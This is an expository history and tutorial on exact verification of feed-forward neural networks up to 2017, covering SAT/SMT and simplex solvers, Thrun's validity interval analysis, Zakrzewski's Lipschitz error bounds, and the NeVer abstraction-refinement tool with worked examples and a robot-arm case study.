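# Exact verification of neural networks before and up to Reluplex, 2010 to 2017

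## Networks, properties and solvers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. An exact verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a claim about the outputs, and returns either a proof that the claim holds everywhere in the region or an input for which it fails. The subject grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves ordinary programs correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, credits Pulina and Tacchella with being the first to encode networks as constraints for verification, in 2010. Three tools, DLV, Reluplex and Planet, made the problem a recognised research area in 2016 and 2017, when engineers were already considering networks for self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance.

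### Layers and activation functions

A feed-forward network computes its output in a single pass, with no loops. The input layer holds the numbers that go in. Every later layer takes the vector v of values from the layer before it, multiplies v by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result:

new values = act(Wv + b)

The values of the last layer, which often has no activation function, are the network's output. The layers between the input and the last layer are the hidden layers. If each node receives the values of all nodes in the preceding layer, the network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Training sets W and b, which are constants during verification.

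Without activation functions the whole network would collapse into one linear function, and verifying it would be easy. Two activation functions matter here. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: it sends 0 to 0.5 and 1 to about 0.73. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z). It has two phases. When its input is positive the ReLU is active and passes the input on unchanged, and when its input is negative the ReLU is inactive and outputs zero. (At exactly zero the two phases agree.)

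Once the phase of a ReLU is known, the node is a linear equation, which solvers handle exactly. No finite set of linear pieces reproduces a sigmoid. Albarghouthi notes that satisfiability becomes undecidable once formulas may contain transcendental functions such as the exponential and the cosine. For the exponential alone, which is all a sigmoid needs, decidability is still an open question. Early work on sigmoid networks therefore had to approximate.

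The running example is a tiny network with a single input x, two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. The hidden values are 3 and 0 when x is 3, and 0 and 3 when x is −3. In both cases y is 3, and in general y = |x|.

The example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes it with a small error. The text says that the network's output is always identical to its input. But in the paper's figure, the edges leaving the input have weights of 1 and −1 and both edges into the output have weights of 1, and the equations in the worked example agree with the figure. The output is therefore |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative. The error does not affect the paper's example, which keeps x between 0 and 1. For negative inputs, however, a reader who relied on y = x would conclude that no input between −1 and 0 can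 produce an output of 0.5, when x = −0.5 does.

### Properties and queries

Verification checks that whenever a network's input satisfies certain constraints, called the precondition, its output satisfies others, called the postcondition. It cannot show that a network is "correct", because nobody can define mathematically what separates, for example, a handwritten 2 from a 7. Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that people train networks for such tasks because they lack a definition of this kind.

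Exact verifiers usually take both the precondition and the postcondition as linear constraints, meaning weighted sums of variables compared with a constant. This form can express useful properties. One property of the ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for a collision avoidance system on unmanned aircraft, concerns an intruder that is far away and slow. Albarghouthi writes it as four linear inequalities. The precondition is that the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The postcondition is that the network's score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 (low scores are good). Local robustness, the property that a classification stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of one input, can also be written this way. For example, "every pixel x lies within 0.1 of the original pixel c" becomes x − c ≤ 0.1 and c − x ≤ 0.1 for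 each pixel.

A property covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot test them one by one and instead searches for a violation. A property with precondition P and postcondition Q holds for a network f if every input x that satisfies P has an output f(x) that satisfies Q. Its negation is that some x satisfies P while f(x) does not satisfy Q. Exactly one of these is true, so proving the property is the same task as showing that its negation has no solution.

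A query is the set of constraints given to the solver, usually a negated property. If some input meets all of them, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and that input is a counterexample to the property. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. For the ACAS Xu property above, the query keeps the three input constraints and requires a score of at least 1,500.

Two queries on the running network will come back in later sections:

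- x between 0 and 1, and y at least 0.5. This is SAT: x = 0.5 meets it, and so does x = 0.8. The claim "y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1" is therefore false.
- x between 0 and 0.4, and y at least 0.5. This is UNSAT, because y = |x| cannot exceed 0.4 there. The claim "y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 0.4" is proved.

Negating a property can introduce an "or". If the property is that "cat" scores higher than every other class, the negation is that dog, or horse, or some other class scores at least as high as cat. A verifier can run one query for each rival class. Ehlers also mentions building the logical combination into the network as an extra output node, which leaves a single linear constraint to check on that node.

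### Testing, incomplete proof and exact verification

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs. One failed test disproves a property, but passed tests, however many, leave the inputs between the tested points unchecked. For example, the claim that the network in the running example keeps y below 0.999 for x between 0 and 1 is false, but the violating inputs fill only a thousandth of the interval, and 1,000 random tests miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the violating region can be a far smaller share of the input space. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work for collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judge insufficient to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

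A verifier is sound if it never reports a violated property as proved. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method. But soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a program that always returns "unknown" meets it.

Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They reason about a superset of what the network can do, so their proofs are reliable, but they sometimes answer "unknown", from which the user can conclude very little. For example, let x range from −0.4 to 0.4 in the running network, and consider again whether y can reach 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, propagates ranges through the network. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 0.4, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 0.8. This range includes 0.5, so the answer is "unknown". The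 true maximum is 0.4, because the two hidden nodes cannot both be large at once, but interval arithmetic does not track this dependence. Had the computed range stayed below 0.5, the proof would have been valid.

Exact verification, also called complete verification, is sound and decides every query in finite time, never returning "unknown". On the same query, an exact method can treat the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, find that y = x in the first and y = −x in the second, and confirm that y does not reach 0.5 in either case.

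Urban and Miné cite Rice's theorem, by which no fully automatic tool can decide correctness for every program, and conclude that builders of software verifiers have to give up automation, generality or completeness. Exact network verifiers give up generality. A feed-forward ReLU network has no loops and finitely many combinations of phases, so a search through them must end, though it may take very long. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a linear property is satisfiable on a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Anyone can quickly check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but for an UNSAT answer users have to trust the verifier or demand a separate proof from it.

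Exact guarantees apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but actual networks use rounded floating-point numbers. Albarghouthi cites work from 2020 in which networks verified as robust over the reals were not robust when the researchers accounted for bit-level arithmetic. The verifier may also round. The Reluplex algorithm is sound, but Katz and colleagues implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and state that this does not guarantee soundness.

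### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are simply true or false. It expects a list of clauses, all of which must hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Take these four:

(not p or q), (not p or r), (not q or not r), (p or s)

The solver begins with a decision, which is a guess, say s = true. This forces no other values, so the solver makes a second decision, p = true. The first clause can now hold only if q = true, and the second only if r = true. Filling in such forced values is called unit propagation. But q and r together violate the third clause, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict to p = true alone and adds "not p" to the list as a new clause, called the conflict clause. It then backtracks, undoing both decisions, and continues with p = false. The fourth clause now forces s = true, and setting q = false satisfies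 the rest, so the formula is satisfiable.

The conflict clause is worth deriving because it is permanent. Since the value of s played no part in the failure, the solver will never try p = true again, whatever the value of s. In a formula with thousands of variables, one short conflict clause can remove a large part of the search. If the conflicts eventually rule out every assignment, the answer is UNSAT. In the worst case, the solver still goes through exponentially many assignments.

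Queries about networks contain inequalities over real numbers, which a SAT solver cannot handle. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with a theory solver, which checks whether a plain list of constraints from one subject, such as linear arithmetic, is consistent. The usual way of connecting the two is called DPLL(T), where DPLL is the classic SAT algorithm, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T stands for the theory.

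The second running query shows how it works. Since y must be at least 0.5, and so cannot be negative, y = |x| amounts to "y = x or y = −x". The full query is

x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.4, y ≥ 0.5, (y = x or y = −x)

The solver replaces each constraint with a true-or-false variable, which gives the formula a and b and c and (d or e). This Boolean abstraction of the query ignores what the constraints mean. The SAT solver must set a, b and c to true, and it guesses that d is true. The theory solver then finds that x ≤ 0.4 (b), y ≥ 0.5 (c) and y = x (d) cannot all hold, and it returns the conflict clause (not b or not c or not d). Unit propagation now makes d false and e true, and the theory solver finds that x ≥ 0 (a), y ≥ 0.5 (c) and y = −x (e) cannot all hold either. It returns a second conflict clause, (not a or not c or not e). Together the two conflict clauses force both d and e to be false, which violates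 (d or e). No guesses remain to undo, so the query is UNSAT.

The SAT solver handles the "or"s and the theory solver handles the "and"s. This architecture was still in use in 2024. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes and builds on NeuralSAT, a verifier that runs the same loop with Boolean variables for whether each neuron is active.

### The simplex method and integer variables

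In linear arithmetic, the theory solver is typically the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. Simplex decides whether a set of linear constraints can all hold at once and, if so, produces a solution. It is better known as a method for linear programming, which seeks the best solution according to a linear objective. A yes-or-no query does not need this optimisation step.

The method first separates equations from bounds. A constraint such as u + v ≥ 2 becomes an equation s = u + v, with a new variable s, and a bound s ≥ 2. Variables on the left of the equations are basic, and their values follow from the non-basic variables on the right. All variables start at 0, which satisfies every equation but perhaps not every bound. Simplex then repeatedly picks a basic variable that is outside its bounds, finds a non-basic variable in its equation that can move within its own bounds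 to reduce the violation, moves it, and swaps the roles of the two variables by rewriting the equations. This swap is called a pivot. If all variables end up within their bounds, the answer is SAT. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move to reduce the violation, the answer is UNSAT.

The first theory check in the SMT example has the equation y = x and the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 and y ≥ 0.5. Both variables start at 0, so y is below its lower bound. Raising y requires raising x, which is below its upper bound, so simplex increases x by 0.5 and pivots. The equation becomes x = y, with both variables at 0.5. Now x is above its upper bound, but lowering it would require lowering y, which is already at its lower bound, so the constraints are UNSAT. If the upper bound on x is 1 instead, as in the first running query, simplex stops after the pivot and returns x =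 y = 0.5.

Simplex always terminates with a suitable rule for choosing variables. Its running time can be exponential, but Ehlers notes that simplex is often faster in practice than the methods guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

Simplex cannot express "or". Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can, because it lets some variables be restricted to whole numbers. A variable that has to be 0 or 1 works as a switch. For example, a modeller can arrange the constraints so that 1 imposes y = x and 0 imposes y = −x. MILP solvers commonly start by letting the switch take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and branch into the two cases if the switch comes out as a fraction. For the kind of queries discussed here, MILP and SMT over linear arithmetic can express the same problems. Albarghouthi thinks that MILP solvers may sometimes be faster, but prefers SMT for its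 flexibility, since an SMT solver can combine arithmetic with other theories, such as those of strings or machine integers.

Constraints containing "or" make the problem hard for both kinds of solver. Albarghouthi observes that without any "or" the problem takes only polynomial time, and in a network the "or"s come mostly from ReLUs. A ReLU contributes one only if it is unstable, meaning that the known bounds on its input do not determine its phase. When x lies between 0 and 0.4, neither hidden node of the running network is unstable, and interval arithmetic alone gives y ≤ 0.4, which answers the query. When x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, both nodes are unstable, and the solver has to split into cases or use a cleverer argument.

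## How neural networks were checked before 2010

Before 2010, engineers mostly kept neural networks away from decisions that could hurt people. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly reported in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that networks in medicine, industrial control and defence usually had only an advisory role, and blamed a "complete absence of analytical certification methods". This was an overstatement, because two methods for proving facts about trained networks already existed, one from machine learning and one from the aircraft industry. Neither seems to have reached the people who wrote safety arguments.

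Developers usually checked a neural network by measuring its error on test examples. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella that introduced the NeVer tool, describes leave-one-out cross-validation, a common way to do this with few examples. With k examples, the developer trains k networks, each on all the examples but one, and measures each network's error on the example left out. The root mean square of these errors estimates how well the training procedure does on new inputs. As evidence of safety, this estimate has two weaknesses: the average error can be low even if a few inputs produce dangerous outputs, and none of the k networks is the one put into service.

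### Safety arguments for certification

Certifiers of ordinary software expect a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British defence standard that Kurd and Kelly follow calls for arguments from both testing and analysis. A network's developer can easily supply test results, but analysis is difficult because nobody can tell what function a network computes by looking at its weights. *Safety critical neural networks* (Morgan and Austin, 1995) had described an earlier obstacle, which was that engineers had no method of specifying a network that was "not open to misinterpretation".

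Kurd and Kelly responded with a list of what a safety case for a network would have to establish. The network's function must match the intended one, or at least a safe part of it. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not make a correct output wrong. It must also tolerate faulty inputs and not produce hazardous outputs. These criteria apply to most types of network, but someone still has to supply the evidence that a particular network meets them. The criterion on hazardous outputs is the closest to later verification, because it defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, and a verifier can take a set of allowed outputs as its postcondition.

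The same researchers then tried to design networks that would be easier to analyse. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, describe a network that represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree. Constraints on the network are meant to prevent failures that engineers have identified. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, base their safety arguments on a constrained network of this kind. The arguments do not apply to an MLP trained in the ordinary way.

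At NASA, Schumann and colleagues faced a harder problem, because their flight controllers contained networks that could keep learning during flight. A proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, addressed how to certify such systems, and the group's work included tools that monitor the network's performance during operation. Pulina and Tacchella cite a 2003 paper by Schumann, Gupta and Nelson as an example of statistical methods that sample input vectors, and note that these methods give only a probabilistic guarantee.

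### Validity interval analysis

The earlier of the two proof methods came from research on rule extraction, which aims to translate a trained network into readable if-then rules. Most techniques turned each node into a rule, which works poorly when individual nodes don't represent anything recognisable. In the mid-1990s, Thrun instead checked whether a proposed rule was true of the whole network, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. A typical rule was "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", where a box is a range for each input. Such a rule is already a verification property, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines rules in the same general form.

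Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, proves a rule by refuting its negation. Suppose the network assigns class C when its output is above a threshold, and the rule is that every input in a given box is assigned class C. The analysis starts with an interval for every node: the box's ranges for the inputs, 0 up to the threshold for the output, and 0 to 1 for any sigmoid node with no known limits. It then tries to show that no input produces node values within all these intervals.

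The analysis examines one layer of weights at a time. Because the sigmoid always increases, an interval for a node's output gives an interval for the weighted sum that goes into the node. For example, an output between 0.5 and 0.73 means a sum between 0 and about 1. These intervals are linear constraints on the values in the preceding layer, so simplex can find the smallest and largest value that each sum can take (the forward phase) and that each node in the preceding layer can take (the backward phase). A new range replaces the old interval whenever it is narrower. The analysis repeats this through all layers in both directions. If the constraints contradict each other, the rule is proved.

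The backward phase makes the method stronger than interval arithmetic. Thrun used sigmoids, but the idea also works for the ReLU because it never decreases. For example, the backward phase can answer the query that interval arithmetic could not, on the network y = |x| with x between −0.4 and 0.4 and y at least 0.5. Each hidden node lies between 0 and 0.4, and the two must add up to at least 0.5, so each must be at least 0.1. ReLU(x) is at least 0.1 only if x is at least 0.1, and ReLU(−x) is at least 0.1 only if x is at most −0.1. No x meets both conditions, so the query is UNSAT.

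Validity interval analysis is nevertheless incomplete. If the network has two copies of each hidden node, then y = 2|x|, and its maximum on the same inputs is 0.8. The analysis still cannot rule out that y reaches 1. The intervals allow any three of the four hidden nodes to contribute up to 1.2 in total, so the fourth may still be 0. No interval shrinks, and the analysis ends without an answer. Thrun recognised that this happens because linear programming treats the layers of weights independently, and he warned that the method can miss correct rules. One of his search strategies partly compensates by splitting a box whenever a proof fails and trying the parts separately; in this example, splitting at x = 0 is enough.

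Thrun tested the method on a network that computed the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. (In the paper, the network has only four inputs, despite the five joints.) The arm could hit the table it stood on, so a joint configuration was safe only if the tip was at or above table height. Starting from random configurations, Thrun enlarged a box around each one as long as the analysis could still prove the corresponding rule. One rule, that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3, covered 17.1 per cent of all configurations.

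Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe were much narrower. In Thrun's results table, total coverage is 30.2 per cent after 10 rules, 47.8 per cent after 100 and 84.4 per cent after 10,000. Thrun writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which contradicts these figures. Each rule was proved only for the network, so the real arm could still hit the table if the network predicted the tip's height wrongly.

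Speed was another limitation, since each round of refinement requires solving many linear programs. Maire (2000) noted in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* that the process can require a lot of computation.

### Zakrzewski's error bounds

Zakrzewski worked on fuel gauges at the aerospace company Goodrich. Software for such gauges can use a look-up table to convert measurements into a quantity of fuel, but the table becomes unwieldy as the number of inputs grows. A small trained network could replace it if regulators would accept one. In his patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that they should, because a network with fixed weights is as deterministic as a table, even though its training may be unpredictable. He reasoned that if engineers can prove that the network stays close to a table that regulators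 already trust, certifying the network should be no harder than certifying the table. The European patent, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), dates the original filing to December 1999. Zakrzewski (2001) presented the method to neural network researchers in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*.

The method combines testing with a limit on how fast the output can change. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, Zakrzewski calculates a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. One of his formulas is

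K = s × (|c₁| × ‖a₁‖ + |c₂| × ‖a₂‖ + …)

Here s is the steepest slope of the activation function (1/4 for the sigmoid), c₁ is the weight from the first hidden node to the output, and ‖a₁‖ is the length of the vector of weights going into that node. The other terms are defined in the same way for the remaining hidden nodes.

The method then runs the network on a uniform grid of test points. With a single input, if two neighbouring points are a distance d apart and give outputs y₁ and y₂, the output between them cannot exceed (y₁ + y₂)/2 + K × d/2. A lower bound follows in the same way, and with more inputs the method uses all the corners of each grid cell. The highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound over all cells hold for the whole region. To bound the network's error against a look-up table, Zakrzewski also uses a limit on how fast the network's slope can change, which gives a tighter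 result but requires a smooth activation function.

The simpler bound on outputs also works for y = |x|. The formula gives K = 2, although the true slope never exceeds 1. Tests at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 produce outputs of 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the bound between neighbours is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, too high to rule out an output of 0.5. With nine points spaced 0.1 apart, the highest bound is 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45, which rules out 0.5. In general, a fine enough grid can prove any output limit that the network stays within by some margin.

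*Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings. Its guarantee holds only if the simulation of the fuel tank and sensors is accurate and the measurement noise stays within assumed limits.

The drawback is the size of the grid. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculated how long testing would take with each input's range divided into 20 intervals and a computer that evaluates the network and the reference function 20 million times a second. Five inputs require about 4 million test points, which take a fraction of a second. Ten inputs take almost ten days, and twenty take more than 400 billion years.

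For larger problems, Zakrzewski therefore gave up the guarantee and tested random points. If a share ε of the input region violates the requirement, M independent random points all miss the violations with probability (1 − ε)^M, regardless of the number of inputs. If ε is one in a billion and the acceptable risk of missing the violations is one in a million, about 14 billion tests without a failure are enough, which would take less than 12 minutes at the same speed.

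A small share of bad inputs does not imply a low failure rate in flight, because a billionth of the input region might contain a situation that aircraft meet every day. Still, testing in operation looks far less practical. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) cites an estimate by Koopman and Wagner that testing for a rate of one failure per billion hours takes at least a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Zakrzewski's conference paper on the randomized method, *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), also discusses whether certification authorities would accept statistical evidence at all.

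### Whether NeVer came first

Pulina and Tacchella wrote in 2010 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated formal verification of "a functional Machine Learning technique". By "functional" they seem to mean a system that computes outputs from inputs without memory, since they exclude Gordon's earlier work on adaptive agents because it concerns systems with discrete states. They also say that the work of Schumann and of Kurd and their colleagues does not use formal methods, which is fair for work that relied on sampling and safety arguments. They cite neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski.

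The claim is wrong if read literally. Thrun proved properties of feed-forward networks over continuous ranges of inputs about fifteen years earlier, and Zakrzewski's grid method gives guaranteed bounds on outputs and errors. A year before NeVer, *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) computed guaranteed bounds on the optimum of a network's output over a given input region. A guaranteed upper bound on the maximum proves that the output never exceeds that value. *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks* (2001) had already explored formal methods for recurrent networks, which feed some of their values back into themselves.

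Later researchers disagree about who was first. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) credit Zakrzewski, to the best of their knowledge, for verifying simple networks with one hidden layer, which overlooks Thrun. Much of the confusion probably arose because the work was spread across separate research communities. Thrun was publishing on rule extraction, Zakrzewski on aircraft software, and Pulina and Tacchella at a conference on computer-aided verification. Even Kurd and Kelly, who saw no analytical methods, cite Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, whose references include a work entitled *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*.

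Albarghouthi describes Pulina and Tacchella as the first to encode neural networks as constraints for verification. This is reasonable if it refers to whole networks, because Thrun had already encoded single layers. Thrun used simplex on one layer of weights at a time, inside his own procedure, and an inconclusive run gave the user no violating input. Zakrzewski did not use a constraint solver. In NeVer, Pulina and Tacchella encoded an approximation of the entire network, the input ranges and the negated property as one set of constraints. They gave these to HySAT, an existing solver, which either proved that no violation was possible or returned a candidate violation to test on the real network.

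## NeVer: proving output bounds by abstraction and refinement

NeVer, short for "Neural networks Verifier", replaces a trained network with a coarser model that a solver can handle, and makes the model more precise whenever it produces a false alarm. Pulina and Tacchella took both ideas from software verification. They based the coarse model on abstract interpretation, a 1977 theory in which an analysis works with sets of values, such as intervals, instead of exact values. To handle false alarms, they adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke and colleagues had developed for model checking, the automatic search through a system's possible states.

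### The property and the abstract network

NeVer handles MLPs with one hidden layer of sigmoid nodes and a single output, which has no activation function of its own:

output = c₁σ(z₁) + c₂σ(z₂) + … + d

Here σ is the sigmoid, z₁ is the weighted sum (including the bias) that goes into the first hidden node, c₁ is the weight from that node to the output, and d is the output bias. Networks of this shape can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, though they may need very many hidden nodes.

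The user supplies a range for each input and two output limits, l and h. The network is safe if its output stays in [l, h] for every input within those ranges. Pulina and Tacchella have in mind quantities that must never go outside their limits, such as the reach of an industrial robot or the dose of a drug.

The sums in the formula are linear, so the sigmoid is the only obstacle. NeVer replaces it with an abstract sigmoid, which maps an interval of inputs to an interval of outputs. The output interval must contain every value the real sigmoid takes on the input interval. It may also contain other values, and these cause the false alarms.

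### The abstract sigmoid

The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, the figure Zakrzewski used in his error bounds, so it rises by at most p/4 over any distance p. NeVer divides the number line into steps of length p, counted from 0. Because the sigmoid always increases, its values on a step that begins at s lie between σ(s) and σ(s) + p/4, so the curve on each step stays inside a box of width p and height p/4. For an input interval [a, b], the abstract output runs from the bottom of the box for the step containing a to the top of the box for the step containing b.

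NeVer finds where a step begins by rounding x down to a multiple of p, which gives p⌊x/p⌋. With p = 0.5, the interval [0.2, 0.9] starts on the step that begins at 0 and ends on the step that begins at 0.5. The abstract output therefore runs from σ(0) = 0.500 to σ(0.5) + 0.125 = 0.747. This range contains the real sigmoid's output on the interval, which runs from 0.550 to 0.711.

Far from 0 the curve is almost flat, and NeVer uses a single box at each end. The lower one covers everything up to x₀, the point where the sigmoid reaches p/4, and the upper one covers everything from x₁, where it reaches 1 − p/4. With p = 0.5 these points are about −1.95 and 1.95. The whole definition has five cases:

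| Position of the input interval [a, b] | Abstract output |
|---|---|
| b ≤ x₀ | [0, p/4] |
| a ≤ x₀ and x₀ < b < x₁ | [0, σ(p⌊b/p⌋) + p/4] |
| x₀ < a and b < x₁ | [σ(p⌊a/p⌋), σ(p⌊b/p⌋) + p/4] |
| x₀ < a < x₁ and b ≥ x₁ | [σ(p⌊a/p⌋), 1] |
| a ≥ x₁ | [1 − p/4, 1] |

The formula in the paper seems to be σ(⌊x/p⌋), without the multiplication by p. This cannot be right, because with p = 0.5 and the single input 0.9 it gives an abstract output of [0.731, 0.856], which misses the true value of 0.711. A verifier built on it could declare an unsafe network safe. The paper's argument about the rise over a step works only with the factor p, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the method. The paper also has no case for an interval that begins below x₀ and ends above x₁, where the output has to be [0, 1].

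A third mistake concerns refinement. Pulina and Tacchella state that reducing p never loosens the interval, but it can, because it also moves the steps. When p is 0.5, the input 0.49 falls on the step that begins at 0, and the upper limit is 0.625. When p is reduced to 0.4545, 0.49 falls on the next step and the upper limit rises to 0.725. The mistake does not affect safety verdicts, because the abstraction is valid for every p. The approximation error also still approaches zero as p does, since for a single input the abstract sigmoid's limits are never more than p/4 from the real value.

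If every output of the abstract network lies in [l, h], so does every output of the real network, because each stage of the abstract calculation includes all the real values. The weighted sums of intervals contain the real weighted sums, the abstract sigmoid contains the real sigmoid, and the final sum contains the real output. An abstract output above h does not prove that a real output can exceed h, since it may be one of the extra values the abstraction adds.

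### The refinement loop

NeVer first trains the network and then repeats the following steps:

1. Build the abstract network for the current p.
2. Give HySAT the constraints of the abstract network, the input ranges and the negated property, which is that the output lies outside [l, h].
3. If HySAT returns UNSAT, report that the network is safe and stop.
4. If HySAT returns SAT, it also supplies a range for each input. Run the real network on the midpoint of these ranges. If the output is outside [l, h], report that the network is unsafe and stop.
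5. Otherwise treat the counterexample as spurious, divide p by a fixed refinement rate r, and go back to the first step.

Testing just the midpoint can miss a real violation elsewhere in the same box, but a miss only leads to another round. NeVer reports "safe" only after an UNSAT answer and "unsafe" only after the real network has produced a forbidden output.

For example, with sigmoids in place of its two ReLUs, the running network outputs σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x. Interval arithmetic cannot prove that this output stays between 0 and 1.1 for x between −1 and 1, because it bounds each sigmoid separately. Each can reach 0.731, so the upper bounds add up to 1.46.

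NeVer can start with p = 0.5 and r = 1.1, the values Pulina and Tacchella use. At x = 0, both abstract sigmoids return [0.5, 0.625], so the abstract output can be as high as 1.25 and HySAT finds a violation. The real output is 1, so the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer divides p by r, which gives 0.4545. The highest abstract output of this network is always 1 + p/2, which is 1.227 in the second round and 1.096 in the eleventh, when p is about 0.193. HySAT then returns UNSAT, which proves the claim.

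The loop succeeds where interval arithmetic fails because the constraints require both nodes to use the same x. The paper's formal safety condition makes this less clear, because it covers every interval of inputs up to the whole region, and on the whole region the abstract network is no better than interval arithmetic. However, NeVer's encoding grows as p shrinks, which suggests that HySAT handles the steps separately.

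In CEGAR, the tool analyses a spurious counterexample to find which part of the model was too coarse, and refines that part. NeVer instead shrinks p for every step of every node, whatever the counterexample was. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method counterexample-triggered, because the counterexample causes a refinement but does not guide it. This makes the method simple, but every spurious counterexample adds constraints throughout the network.

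### Whether the loop always ends

Pulina and Tacchella call their algorithm complete but do not prove that it terminates. It does end if the real output keeps some distance from both limits and HySAT answers every query. For a single input, the abstract output is never further from the real output than

(p/4) × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

Once p is small enough that this error is at most the distance to the nearer limit, the abstract network has no violations left. In the example, the distance is 0.1 and both output weights are 1, so p = 0.2 is small enough.

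The hard case is a network whose maximum output is exactly h. If the claim in the example were "the output stays between 0 and 1", it would be true, but the abstract network could always reach 1 + p/2, which is more than 1 for every p. HySAT would keep finding violations, the midpoint test would keep rejecting them, and the loop would continue until the computer ran out of time or memory.

The loop can also run forever on an unsafe network. Suppose that the output is σ(x), that x lies between 0 and 0.9, and that the limit h is 0.7. The real violations are the inputs above 0.847. For almost any p, some inputs just below 0.847 also violate the limit in the abstract network, and HySAT may return one of these instead of a real violation. If it did so every time, the loop would never end. This is unlikely in practice, but it means that NeVer is sound without being exact.

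A bound that the output reaches exactly can be hard to prove for ReLU networks too, if the verifier refines in the wrong place. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. One hidden node passes on x, the other computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum. The maximum is exactly 1, but a verifier that repeatedly halves the range of x never proves this. The piece next to x = 1 always contains inputs on both sides of the line y = x, so the second node remains unstable there and the computed upper bound stays slightly above 1.

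Hjort and Rezine cut the input region along the line y = x instead. The network is linear on each side of the line, and a single cut is enough for the proof. No such cut exists for a sigmoid, because no part of its curve is straight.

### The robot arm study

Pulina and Tacchella tested their method on a robot arm, as Thrun had. Their arm was a PUMA 500, a common industrial model. The network had three hidden nodes and predicted one coordinate of the arm's tip from the angles of the six joints. It took 0.64 seconds to train on 141 examples from a simulator. In these examples the coordinate always lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the desired property was that the network's predictions never leave this range.

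The network did well by the usual standard, leave-one-out cross-validation, with a root mean square error of 2.4 centimetres and a largest error of 12.3 centimetres. But NeVer found a joint configuration for which the prediction was outside ±0.35 metres. The researchers then widened the limits until NeVer could prove the network safe. The network still violated limits of ±0.55 metres but was safe at ±0.575 metres, a range about 64 per cent wider than the desired one. The violation at ±0.55 metres means that some input produces a prediction at least 20 centimetres beyond any position in the training data, which one would not expect from the cross-validation errors.

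The checks near the true maximum took the most rounds and the most time. NeVer needed 12 rounds of the loop to find the violation at ±0.55 and 11 to prove ±0.575, and each check took between six and seven seconds. It proved ±0.6 and ±0.65 in the first round, in about 0.8 seconds each.

These times depend on starting with a coarse abstraction. To measure the cost of precision, Pulina and Tacchella repeated the check at ±0.65 with smaller values of p. A single round was enough every time, so the extra precision gained nothing:

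| Step length p | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | HySAT's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) |

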